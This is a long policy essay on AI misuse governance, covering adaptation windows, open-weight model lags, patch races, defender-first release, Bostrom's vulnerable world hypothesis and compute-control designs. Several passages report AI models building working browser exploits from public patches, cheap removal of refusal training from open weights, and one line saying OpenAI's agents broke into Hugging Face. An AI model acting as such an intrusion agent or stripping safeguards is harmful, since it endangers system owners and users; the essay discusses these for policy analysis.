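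In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between following the most advanced models and keeping a fixed capability from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A government can do the first by watching the few companies able to afford those models, but the second requires watching more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

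A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, block some of them or improve the safeguards. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this, since people who have the weights can often reverse the training cheaply.

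*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. The comparison holds best for the stakes and the politics. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, could do harm on a vast scale, and are wanted by rival states. The comparison is weakest on control, because AI is software, changes quickly and is hard to inspect. There is also no shared view of AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

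Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material, because they are physical and few companies can make them. Baker (2023), one of the works in Hatz's review, argues that verifying limits on AI might become no harder than verifying nuclear limits has been, if inspectors concentrate on things like chips and governments develop the methods in time. Other works in the review are more sceptical. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them do nothing about models that are already published. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a computing centre with hundreds of thousands.

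Hatz argues that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies not to copy. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China could see a plan to restrict advanced AI in the same way.

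### The adaptation window

The adaptation window, W, is the time between a capability's first appearance among a few actors and its wide availability. D is the time defenders need, from that first appearance, to put a working defence in place. If D is shorter than W, the defence is ready before most attackers have the capability. If D is longer, society is exposed for D − W.

Suppose W is 5 months and D is 12 months. Society is then exposed for 7 months, and a restriction that delays the spread by 2 months cuts this to 5. Restriction eliminates this exposure only if it makes W longer than D. If nobody is building a defence, restriction only postpones the danger.

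Defenders can also start work before a capability arrives. If they start when they foresee it F months ahead, the defence is ready in time whenever D is shorter than W + F. Correctly forecasting a capability F months ahead therefore gives defenders as much extra time as delaying wider access by F months, and it doesn't require anyone to withhold a model.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a reasonable measure of W. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of this lag, and AISI has published its own for cyber skills. The Decoder's article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports another from the firm Lyptus Research, which timed human experts on the same kinds of task.

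| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

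All of these lags are well under a year, but it is less clear that the cyber gap is still closing. The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of those simulations than short tasks.

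A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag in general capability corresponded to a gap about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

The period of restricted access can be shorter than experts expect. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026 and predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. That summer, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open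 AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

By that test, W was about five months. GLM-5.3 was further behind on other measures, and a model can match another on one skill without matching it on the rest. No equally good measurement exists for biological weapons, so the table's figures should not be applied to them.

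### Software patches and vaccines

Defenders can fix software quickly if they know what is wrong with it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users in its next major version. D can be only weeks for a browser that updates itself.

Many organisations take much longer to install updates. Some test them first, and others run equipment that nobody has updated for years. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that organisations took about 55 days from a patch's release to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year.

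Those delays can do a lot of damage. Microsoft issued a patch for one Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

A published patch also starts a second, much shorter race, because attackers can use it to find where the flaw was. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 access to changes that Mozilla had made public in Firefox's code but had not yet sent to users. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and cost roughly $1,000.

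Epoch AI reported a flaw that all six attacks relied on, and Mozilla closed it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome despite about $100,000 of attempts, so the result may not apply to every browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But this precaution helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix in two days. Developers now need to get patches to users almost as soon as the code is public.

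Vaccines take longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds their development, counts 326 days from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. Producing and distributing enough doses took longer still. WHO wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021, and 92 of its 194 member states missed the target.

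Protective equipment is simpler to make but still slow to produce in quantity. The manufacturer 3M raised its US output of high-grade masks from about 22 million a month in January 2020 to about 95 million by the end of the year. Even at the higher rate, making one mask for each American would take about three and a half months.

| Defence | Time it took | Finished within five months? |
|---|---|---|
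| Organisations fix half of the serious flaws under attack | 55 days | Yes |
| Organisations fix 92% of them | About a year | No |
| First fully tested Covid-19 vaccine | 326 days | No |
| 3M roughly quadruples its US mask output | Most of a year | No |
| 40% of every country vaccinated against Covid-19 | More than 23 months | No |

Another disadvantage of vaccines is that defenders usually can't make one against an engineered disease until they have seen it, whereas they can look for software flaws before anyone attacks. The adaptation window is more useful for preparations that work against many diseases, such as vaccine factories that can switch products, stores of masks and better ventilation. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Masks and clean air would have to protect people until then, so governments would need to have replaced the masks in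 their stores before they expired.

### Using the time

Toner calls the window an "adaptation buffer" and focuses mainly on how to use it. She accepts that AI may soon make some terrible attacks much easier, but disagrees that governments must therefore keep such models from most people indefinitely. She argues that a system strict enough to attempt this would become more intrusive each year as costs fell, and would still fail. She would rather teach operators of power and water systems what to expect, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving disease monitoring, and stockpiling protective equipment.

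She supports keeping the newest models private for months or years, because it lengthens the buffer, and testing them for dangerous skills, because it gives earlier warning. Her position is therefore closer than it first appears to that of people who call for nonproliferation but privately have in mind a delay of a year or two. She differs more from people who expect the restriction to last.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to choose defences by tracing harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restriction acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

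| What adaptation does | Example for a cyberattack on a power grid |
|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Agreements to prosecute attackers abroad |
| Defence makes the use less likely to succeed | AI tools that find intrusions, and shared warnings |
| Remedy limits the damage after it succeeds | Spare equipment and plans for rapid repair |

The framework is useful mainly as a checklist, since Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how well any of these measures would work. But it does show a neglected advantage of preparing for wider access over restricting it. Restricting a virology model hinders students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, whereas spare transformers for the power grid help after an AI attack, a storm or an ordinary fault.

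### How the balance of attack and defence shifts

A capability that helps both attackers and defenders could end up favouring either. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an army with few soldiers on a long border leaves gaps for an invader, but if both armies grow enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

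A simple model shows how this might work for software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance of finding any one of them. An attack is possible if the attackers find at least one flaw that the defenders have missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that an attack is possible |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
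| 99% | 9% |

As tools improve, the danger rises until both sides find about half of the flaws, then falls. It returns to its starting level when each side finds 90%. Very good tools therefore favour the defender.

Giving defenders the tools first can prevent much of this. If defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, the chance of an attack is about 10%. Once attackers catch up, the chance returns to 61% unless defenders have improved further.

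The model assumes that defenders repair everything they find and that nobody adds new flaws. Real programs change constantly, and Verizon's figures show how slowly some repairs happen. The pattern also depends on defenders eventually being able to fix every weakness. That is plausible for a browser, but much less so for the human body or a city within range of nuclear missiles.

Experience with older security tools gives some reason for optimism. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that for years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding certain flaws. The tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders know their own systems better. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough. When computer worms first spread through networks,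 teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that societies should deliberately shift the balance towards defence by speeding up technologies such as air filters, early detection of disease and software that is provably free of certain errors. His reason is partly political, since people who can protect themselves cheaply have less need of a powerful authority. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and helped it to remain decentralised.

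Defensive technology is often hard to distinguish from offensive technology. A model that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief. An air filter has no such offensive use, so Buterin's case is stronger for physical protection than for AI tools. He has also accepted that defence may need more time than ordinary progress allows. In a January 2025 essay, he discussed giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a cut would lengthen W for everyone, but it would require a degree of central control over chips, which is in some tension with his other aims.

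### Releasing models to defenders first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a large test of whether early access helps defenders. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, but not to the public. Mozilla also had access, and its *The zero-days are numbered* declared that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

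A comparison with other companies suggests a smaller effect. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* quotes a summary of a study of 13 firms in the project. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had barred from the project, but only about 40% more than expected from the record of 26 large firms from outside China.

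The second comparison is probably fairer because its firms are more like the 13. But Anthropic chose the participants, and it may have picked companies that were about to put more work into security anyway. The study also counted the flaws that firms disclosed rather than failed attacks. Freelance researchers who had been looking for flaws in the 13 firms' software moved on to other companies' software, so those companies may have benefited too.

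OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its cyber abilities. The company said in September that only a small group of testers would have them in full. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research. It offers the model to selected customers of its Daybreak programme and plans to widen access over time, according to a post quoted by Mediafax. Restricting only the cyber abilities lets ordinary users have the rest of a model before defenders finish preparing, but it depends on users being unable to get around the safeguards.

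Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while giving selected security partners early access, but only by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company said its systems had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. At launch it had publicly disclosed 53 and was still notifying the projects about the rest (My Big Plunge, *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*). Two weeks is far too short for volunteers to repair thousands of flaws. Because flaws have become easy to find, funding the people who fix them may now do more for security than another model that finds them.

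### Objections to relying on preparation

Preparation fails if no defence exists or a society cannot afford one. No country can count on stopping a large nuclear attack, and an engineered disease might spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. Toner concedes that her strategy might not prevent a catastrophe, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

One reply is that an attack has several stages, and defenders can restrict a different one. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Screening orders for synthetic DNA also restricts access, but to a physical product that a laboratory has to ship. This is a good reason to start with such controls, though they don't help against an attacker who needs nothing physical. If defenders can't block any stage of an attack, the case for much stronger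 control has to be considered separately.

Another objection is that attackers adapt faster. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that openness also helps defenders. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Both points are sound, but Hugging Face employs AI engineers, so its experience may not carry over to hospitals. Hospitals would gain more from suppliers who are paid to keep their equipment updated than from permission to download a model.

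Governments are slow as well. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience gets too little attention because it needs many agencies, companies and local authorities to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They consider restriction brittle because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed. This is a strong argument against relying on restriction, but a weaker one against a delay of several months, which could still help if defenders use the time.

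Restriction also gives power to whoever decides on access. Only one bank was in the group of 13, and its competitors had to wait. The programmer jyn believes Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good but was uneasy that the companies went on to sell them as products. A developer that profits from early access has a reason to keep it exclusive for longer than safety requires.

The American government has overreached in this way before. In the 1990s it worried that criminals might use encryption software, so it restricted exports and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that keeping AI from spreading would lead to licences for each new model and limits on what researchers may publish.

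A short restriction with a fixed end date would reduce that danger. A government could require developers to give hospitals, utilities and open-source projects early access on the same terms as large companies, and to publish how they choose who gets it. It could allow an extension only if defenders showed what they still had to fix and how long the work would take.

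## The argument that safety requires much stronger control

Delay and preparation are of little use against a weapon that almost anyone can make and no one can defend against. A society facing such a weapon might survive only by stopping everyone who tried to use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether technological progress could eventually make far stronger policing and global governance necessary for survival.

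### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be un-invented. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

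Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is Bostrom's name for a world order like the present one, which has three features:

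- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Most people and states pursue ordinary interests such as money, power and comfort, but a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

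Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold far below extinction because a disaster from which humanity could recover might still be bad enough to justify drastic measures.

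### Four kinds of vulnerability

The best-known thought experiment is Bostrom's "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, rather than fissile material. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Before long, any science student could have destroyed a city, and a few would have done so.

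Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each attack does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions in that time, civilisation would probably last only a few years. AI misuse by small groups is a Type-1 vulnerability if a model could supply the skills such a team now lacks.

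Nuclear rivalry between states belongs to Type-2a, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. In his "safe first strike" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and launches were hard to detect, so neither superpower could rely on its second-strike forces. Whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, and each would have been tempted to attack for fear that the other was about to. Real second-strike forces make that temptation much weaker, but he notes that better sensors and AI now threaten the smaller and less sophisticated arsenals. He also puts a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in this category. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

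In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of around 3°C. People there burn fuel because each of them gains a little from it, even though nobody wants a disaster.

Type-0 covers accidents in which even well-coordinated, responsible people go ahead because they have misjudged the danger. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but experts have miscalculated before. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release 6 megatons, but it released 15 because a form of lithium they had left out of the calculation also reacted. *Which Future?* (Nielsen,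 2026) says that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

### The argument step by step

For misuse by small groups, the case for stronger control has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Technological development will continue.
2. It will eventually enable a few people acting together, or even one person, to devastate civilisation.
3. Among the many people with that ability, some would use it.
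4. Present institutions cannot stop all of them.
5. Survival therefore requires policing that can stop them in advance, and global governance that can make every state carry out such policing.

The conclusion mentions global governance because a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI software would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers would intervene if something looked suspicious. At $140 a year per person, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. The main reasons to resist it are the loss of liberty and the risk that a government would abuse it.

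For nuclear rivalry, the argument supports only the part of this conclusion that concerns control over states, because surveillance of citizens does not restrain their government. Bostrom adds that tighter control at home may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. The remedy for a "safe first strike" is an authority able to forbid the weapons and inspect every state, or some other way of making governments cooperate reliably.

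### How risk grows with the number of capable people

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a simple model of the danger when many people are able to end civilisation. If N people each have a chance p of doing so in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that nobody does it in T years is (1 − p)^(N × T). The chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 0.7/(N × p) years.

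The table assumes that each capable person has a one in ten million chance of succeeding in any year. This figure is not a measurement, although an earlier model that Sotos cites also used it.

| Capable people | Chance of disaster in a year | In a century | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | about 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 700 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 63% | about 70 |
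| 1 million | 9.5% | over 99.9% | about 7 |

The level of malice is the same in every row of the table, so the danger rises only because more people have the ability to cause harm. A technology that spreads skill could therefore be dangerous even if it changed nobody's intentions.

Sotos estimated how many people might one day have the ability by counting the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques. About 180,000 people appeared on at least five such articles between 2008 and 2015. A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), applies the same formula to these 180,000 people, assigns each a yearly chance of one in a million, and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. For nuclear weapons, both papers put the number of capable people at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

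These results depend almost entirely on guesses about p. Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million chance that a person will do something no one has ever done. If p were one in a billion, a million capable people would pose a risk of 0.1% a year instead of 9.5%. The model also assumes that a weapon never fails when used, and that N and p stay constant. A failed attack would probably lead governments to tighten security, though it might also inspire imitators. Sotos accepts that better defences would shrink N, because anyone a defence can stop is no longer able to end civilisation.

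An average risk per person can also hide how much of the danger comes from a few people. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* considers 2,755 people and families rich enough to spend $1 billion on making a plague. If each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a year, the median survival time would be 251 years. Raising just one person's chance to 15% would cut it to 4.2 years. Finding that person would then remove nearly all the risk, and watching the others would add almost no protection. Universal surveillance makes most sense if the danger is spread thinly over many people, or if nobody can tell in advance who is dangerous.

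### Whether technology has to go in this direction

Stopping all technological development would avoid the problem, but Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particular technologies, such as laser uranium enrichment, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but could also make bombs much easier to build. His principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. He does not think this is enough where protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

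The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that Bostrom gives up on steering technology too soon. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that the urn makes invention look random, although every technology grows out of earlier ones through many deliberate steps. Researchers could therefore map which technologies depend on which, find the dangerous ones in advance, and leave them undeveloped. Other development could then continue without producing the weapon on which Bostrom's argument depends.

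Such a map would be valuable if it worked, but Szilard's case shows how hard it could be to draw. He had his idea on a walk, after reading in that day's newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Ćirković replies to doubters by listing experts who wrongly declared some technology impossible. But those mistakes also show how often experts fail to see what is coming, so the people drawing the map could fail too. A good map would also show attackers where to look.

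### Whether small groups are becoming more destructive

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that ordinary people are gaining the power to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that many people claim such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft and computer hacking, but that he has never seen a data series showing it for any of them.

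Hanson quotes two others who had looked for a trend in how much damage individuals or small groups can do. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

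Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds. In 2003 one man killed 192 people with an old technology, fire, when he lit petrol on an underground train in Daegu, South Korea. Rich and determined groups have killed fewer people than one might fear. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried to make biological weapons. Its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed 14.

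One reply is that the hypothesis doesn't predict a steady trend. A single discovery could break the trend, and nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima from a graph of explosives drawn in 1938. This is fair, but it also means the past provides no positive evidence for the hypothesis. Bostrom's case then rests on how many technologies remain undiscovered and how little anyone knows about them.

AI provides a better reply to Hanson's doubt. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it would give people more power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not the AI itself escapes control. Since 2018, a data series of roughly the kind Hanson wanted has appeared for cyber skills. AISI's tests show the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubling within months. But the series measures what models can do in a test,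 not how many people an attacker can kill. In biology, where mass death is most plausible, the one randomised trial found that AI gave novices no significant benefit, though it used models from 2025. Hanson's doubt is therefore less convincing than it was about cyberattack, but still reasonable about weapons that kill.

### Whether somebody would use the weapon

Bostrom argues that almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, will appeal to a few people in a large population. Their reasons might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment.

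At one in a million, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Among Sotos's 180,000 experts, the expected number would be 0.18, so most likely there would be none. The premise that somebody would use the weapon is therefore very plausible if everyone can make it, but much less certain if only specialists can. Even among 8,000 willing people, many would lack the patience or competence to succeed, though this is less reassuring if AI can do the planning for them.

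Societies might also reduce the number of people who want to destroy everything. Ćirković points out that experience can push people into the apocalyptic residual. He suggests that totalitarian rule is one important cause, through both the ideologies it spreads and the despair of its victims. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He therefore recommends resisting totalitarianism and helping radicalised people give up their views. Heavy surveillance could radicalise some of the people it was meant to restrain.

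A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković offers no study of how real attackers came to want mass death. But researchers could investigate his suggestion, and doing so would be useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false.

Bostrom had already considered changing motives, and estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one, if each could kill billions, or thousands, if each could kill a million people at most. His 10% figure assumes the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across three powers of ten, from 1 to 1,000. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the required number lies between the old number of attackers and the new one. That range covers 0.3 of a power of ten, or 10% of the possibilities.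 Across six powers of ten, it would cover 5%.

In Sotos's model, making people less likely to attack reduces the risk more when few people are capable of attacking. With 10,000 capable people, halving each person's chance of attacking would cut the risk of disaster over a century from 9.5% to 4.9%. With a million, it would cut the risk only from more than 99.9% to 99.3%, although it would double the time until disaster became more likely than not, from 7 years to 14. Work on motives is therefore most useful early, together with measures that keep the number of capable people small. Bostrom similarly recommends screening laboratory staff while a dangerous technique still needs specialists.

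### Whether ordinary institutions could stop them

Police and intelligence services already foil many plots, but they do not need to foil every one, because societies survive ordinary terrorism. The standard would be much higher for a weapon that could devastate civilisation. In the table's last row, police could bring the yearly risk down to 0.1% only by stopping 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the risk over a century would still be 9.5%. To get that below 1%, they would have to stop about 99.9%.

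With 1,000 capable people, the risk is only 1% a century even without new policing. Whether present institutions are good enough therefore depends largely on how many people have the dangerous capability. Bostrom lists measures that could keep it from spreading, such as background checks in certain laboratories, stricter checks on customers who buy biological supplies, and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of selling the machines that make it. None of these would have helped against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom supports starting with them, but warns that each covers only some of the possible weapons and may work only for a time.

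Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for clear evidence and then act. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system like the panopticon would take many years to build, and governments might have far less warning than that, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this could make oppression more likely.

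The blogger example assumes the worst case. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies would require specialised equipment and skills for several years before ordinary people could use them. Governments would then have time for stronger measures aimed at the particular danger, if they noticed it and acted quickly. Their record on AI rules gives some reason to share his worry about whether they would act quickly enough.

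### Whether anyone could prove the hypothesis wrong

It seems that nothing people could observe before a disaster would refute the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis has no date attached, so if a century passes without a devastating invention, a believer can answer that it is still to come. If the world adopts strict controls and survives, that is also consistent with the hypothesis, which only concerns what would happen without them. Ćirković has a related complaint about Bostrom's claim that humanity has merely been lucky so far, which is that luck is very hard to prove.

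Even a claim that cannot be refuted in practice can be more or less probable. The record so far counts slightly against the hypothesis. Devastation falls well short of extinction, so survivors would have noticed an earlier case, and no one has. But few past inventions could have killed a billion people under any circumstances, so the record is weak evidence about future biology or AI. Ćirković expects that a map of possible technologies would help researchers judge the hypothesis better.

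Governments could also replace it with claims that have dates and details, such as the claim that by 2040 five trained people with a year and an ordinary laboratory will be able to make a disease that kills 15% of humanity. Researchers can look for evidence on that claim through laboratory trials, tests of DNA suppliers and forecasts, and in 2040 they would know whether it had come true. Without such evidence, a government that wanted permanent emergency powers because a black ball might appear at any time would be basing a very large demand on a thought experiment.

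Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He describes his argument as a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether these measures would be good on balance, and he says almost nothing about their disadvantages, which he considers well known.

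Hanson finds that last choice unsatisfactory. He argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of strong government in the far future should look equally hard for new harms. He worries that policy built around unlikely extremes could go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. An unlikely disaster that strong government would prevent has to be weighed against one that it would cause, and nobody has a reliable way to compare the two.

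## The dangers of central control and ways to limit them

Central control can mean anything from a few hundred visiting inspectors to a world government that watches everybody. The more power a design gives the controllers, the more damage they could do, so an argument for one design may not justify another that gives them more power.

### Four designs

The mildest form of central control leaves dangerous work to individual countries and centralises only information about it. The IAEA, for example, can report that uranium is missing, but it can't seize any. Even this limited power can be abused. In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons, which supported Iraq's complaint that the inspections were a cover for espionage.

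Verified limits on AI computing power would give the centre some control as well as information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing. A worldwide registry would track advanced chips, sellers would check their customers' identities, and governments would set production quotas. The chips themselves could enforce part of the limit, for example by running only while their licence lasted or connecting only with a fixed group of other chips.

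Proposals of this kind often include a ceiling of 10^25 operations for a training run and closer scrutiny for computing centres that reach 10^20 operations a second. A centre running at that speed would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours, so monthly inspections would come too late. The design therefore combines automatic limits with later audits, much as employers withhold income tax from wages before the tax office checks anyone's accounts.

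Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware needs further development and that the political will may not exist. They also expect better training methods to make any fixed ceiling out of date, so a panel of experts would have to revise it regularly. At the eight-month halving time that Epoch AI estimated, keeping a given capability out of reach for five years would mean lowering the ceiling about 180-fold. Lowering it would gradually widen the authority's oversight, possibly from a few giant companies to universities and small firms.

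Under an international monopoly, states would hand over the dangerous activity itself. A world government with preventive policing, such as Bostrom's system of wearable cameras, would control armed force and know what everybody was doing.

| Design | What the centre holds | What states keep | How controllers could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of national programmes | Information about sites and materials | The programmes themselves | Spying for one government |
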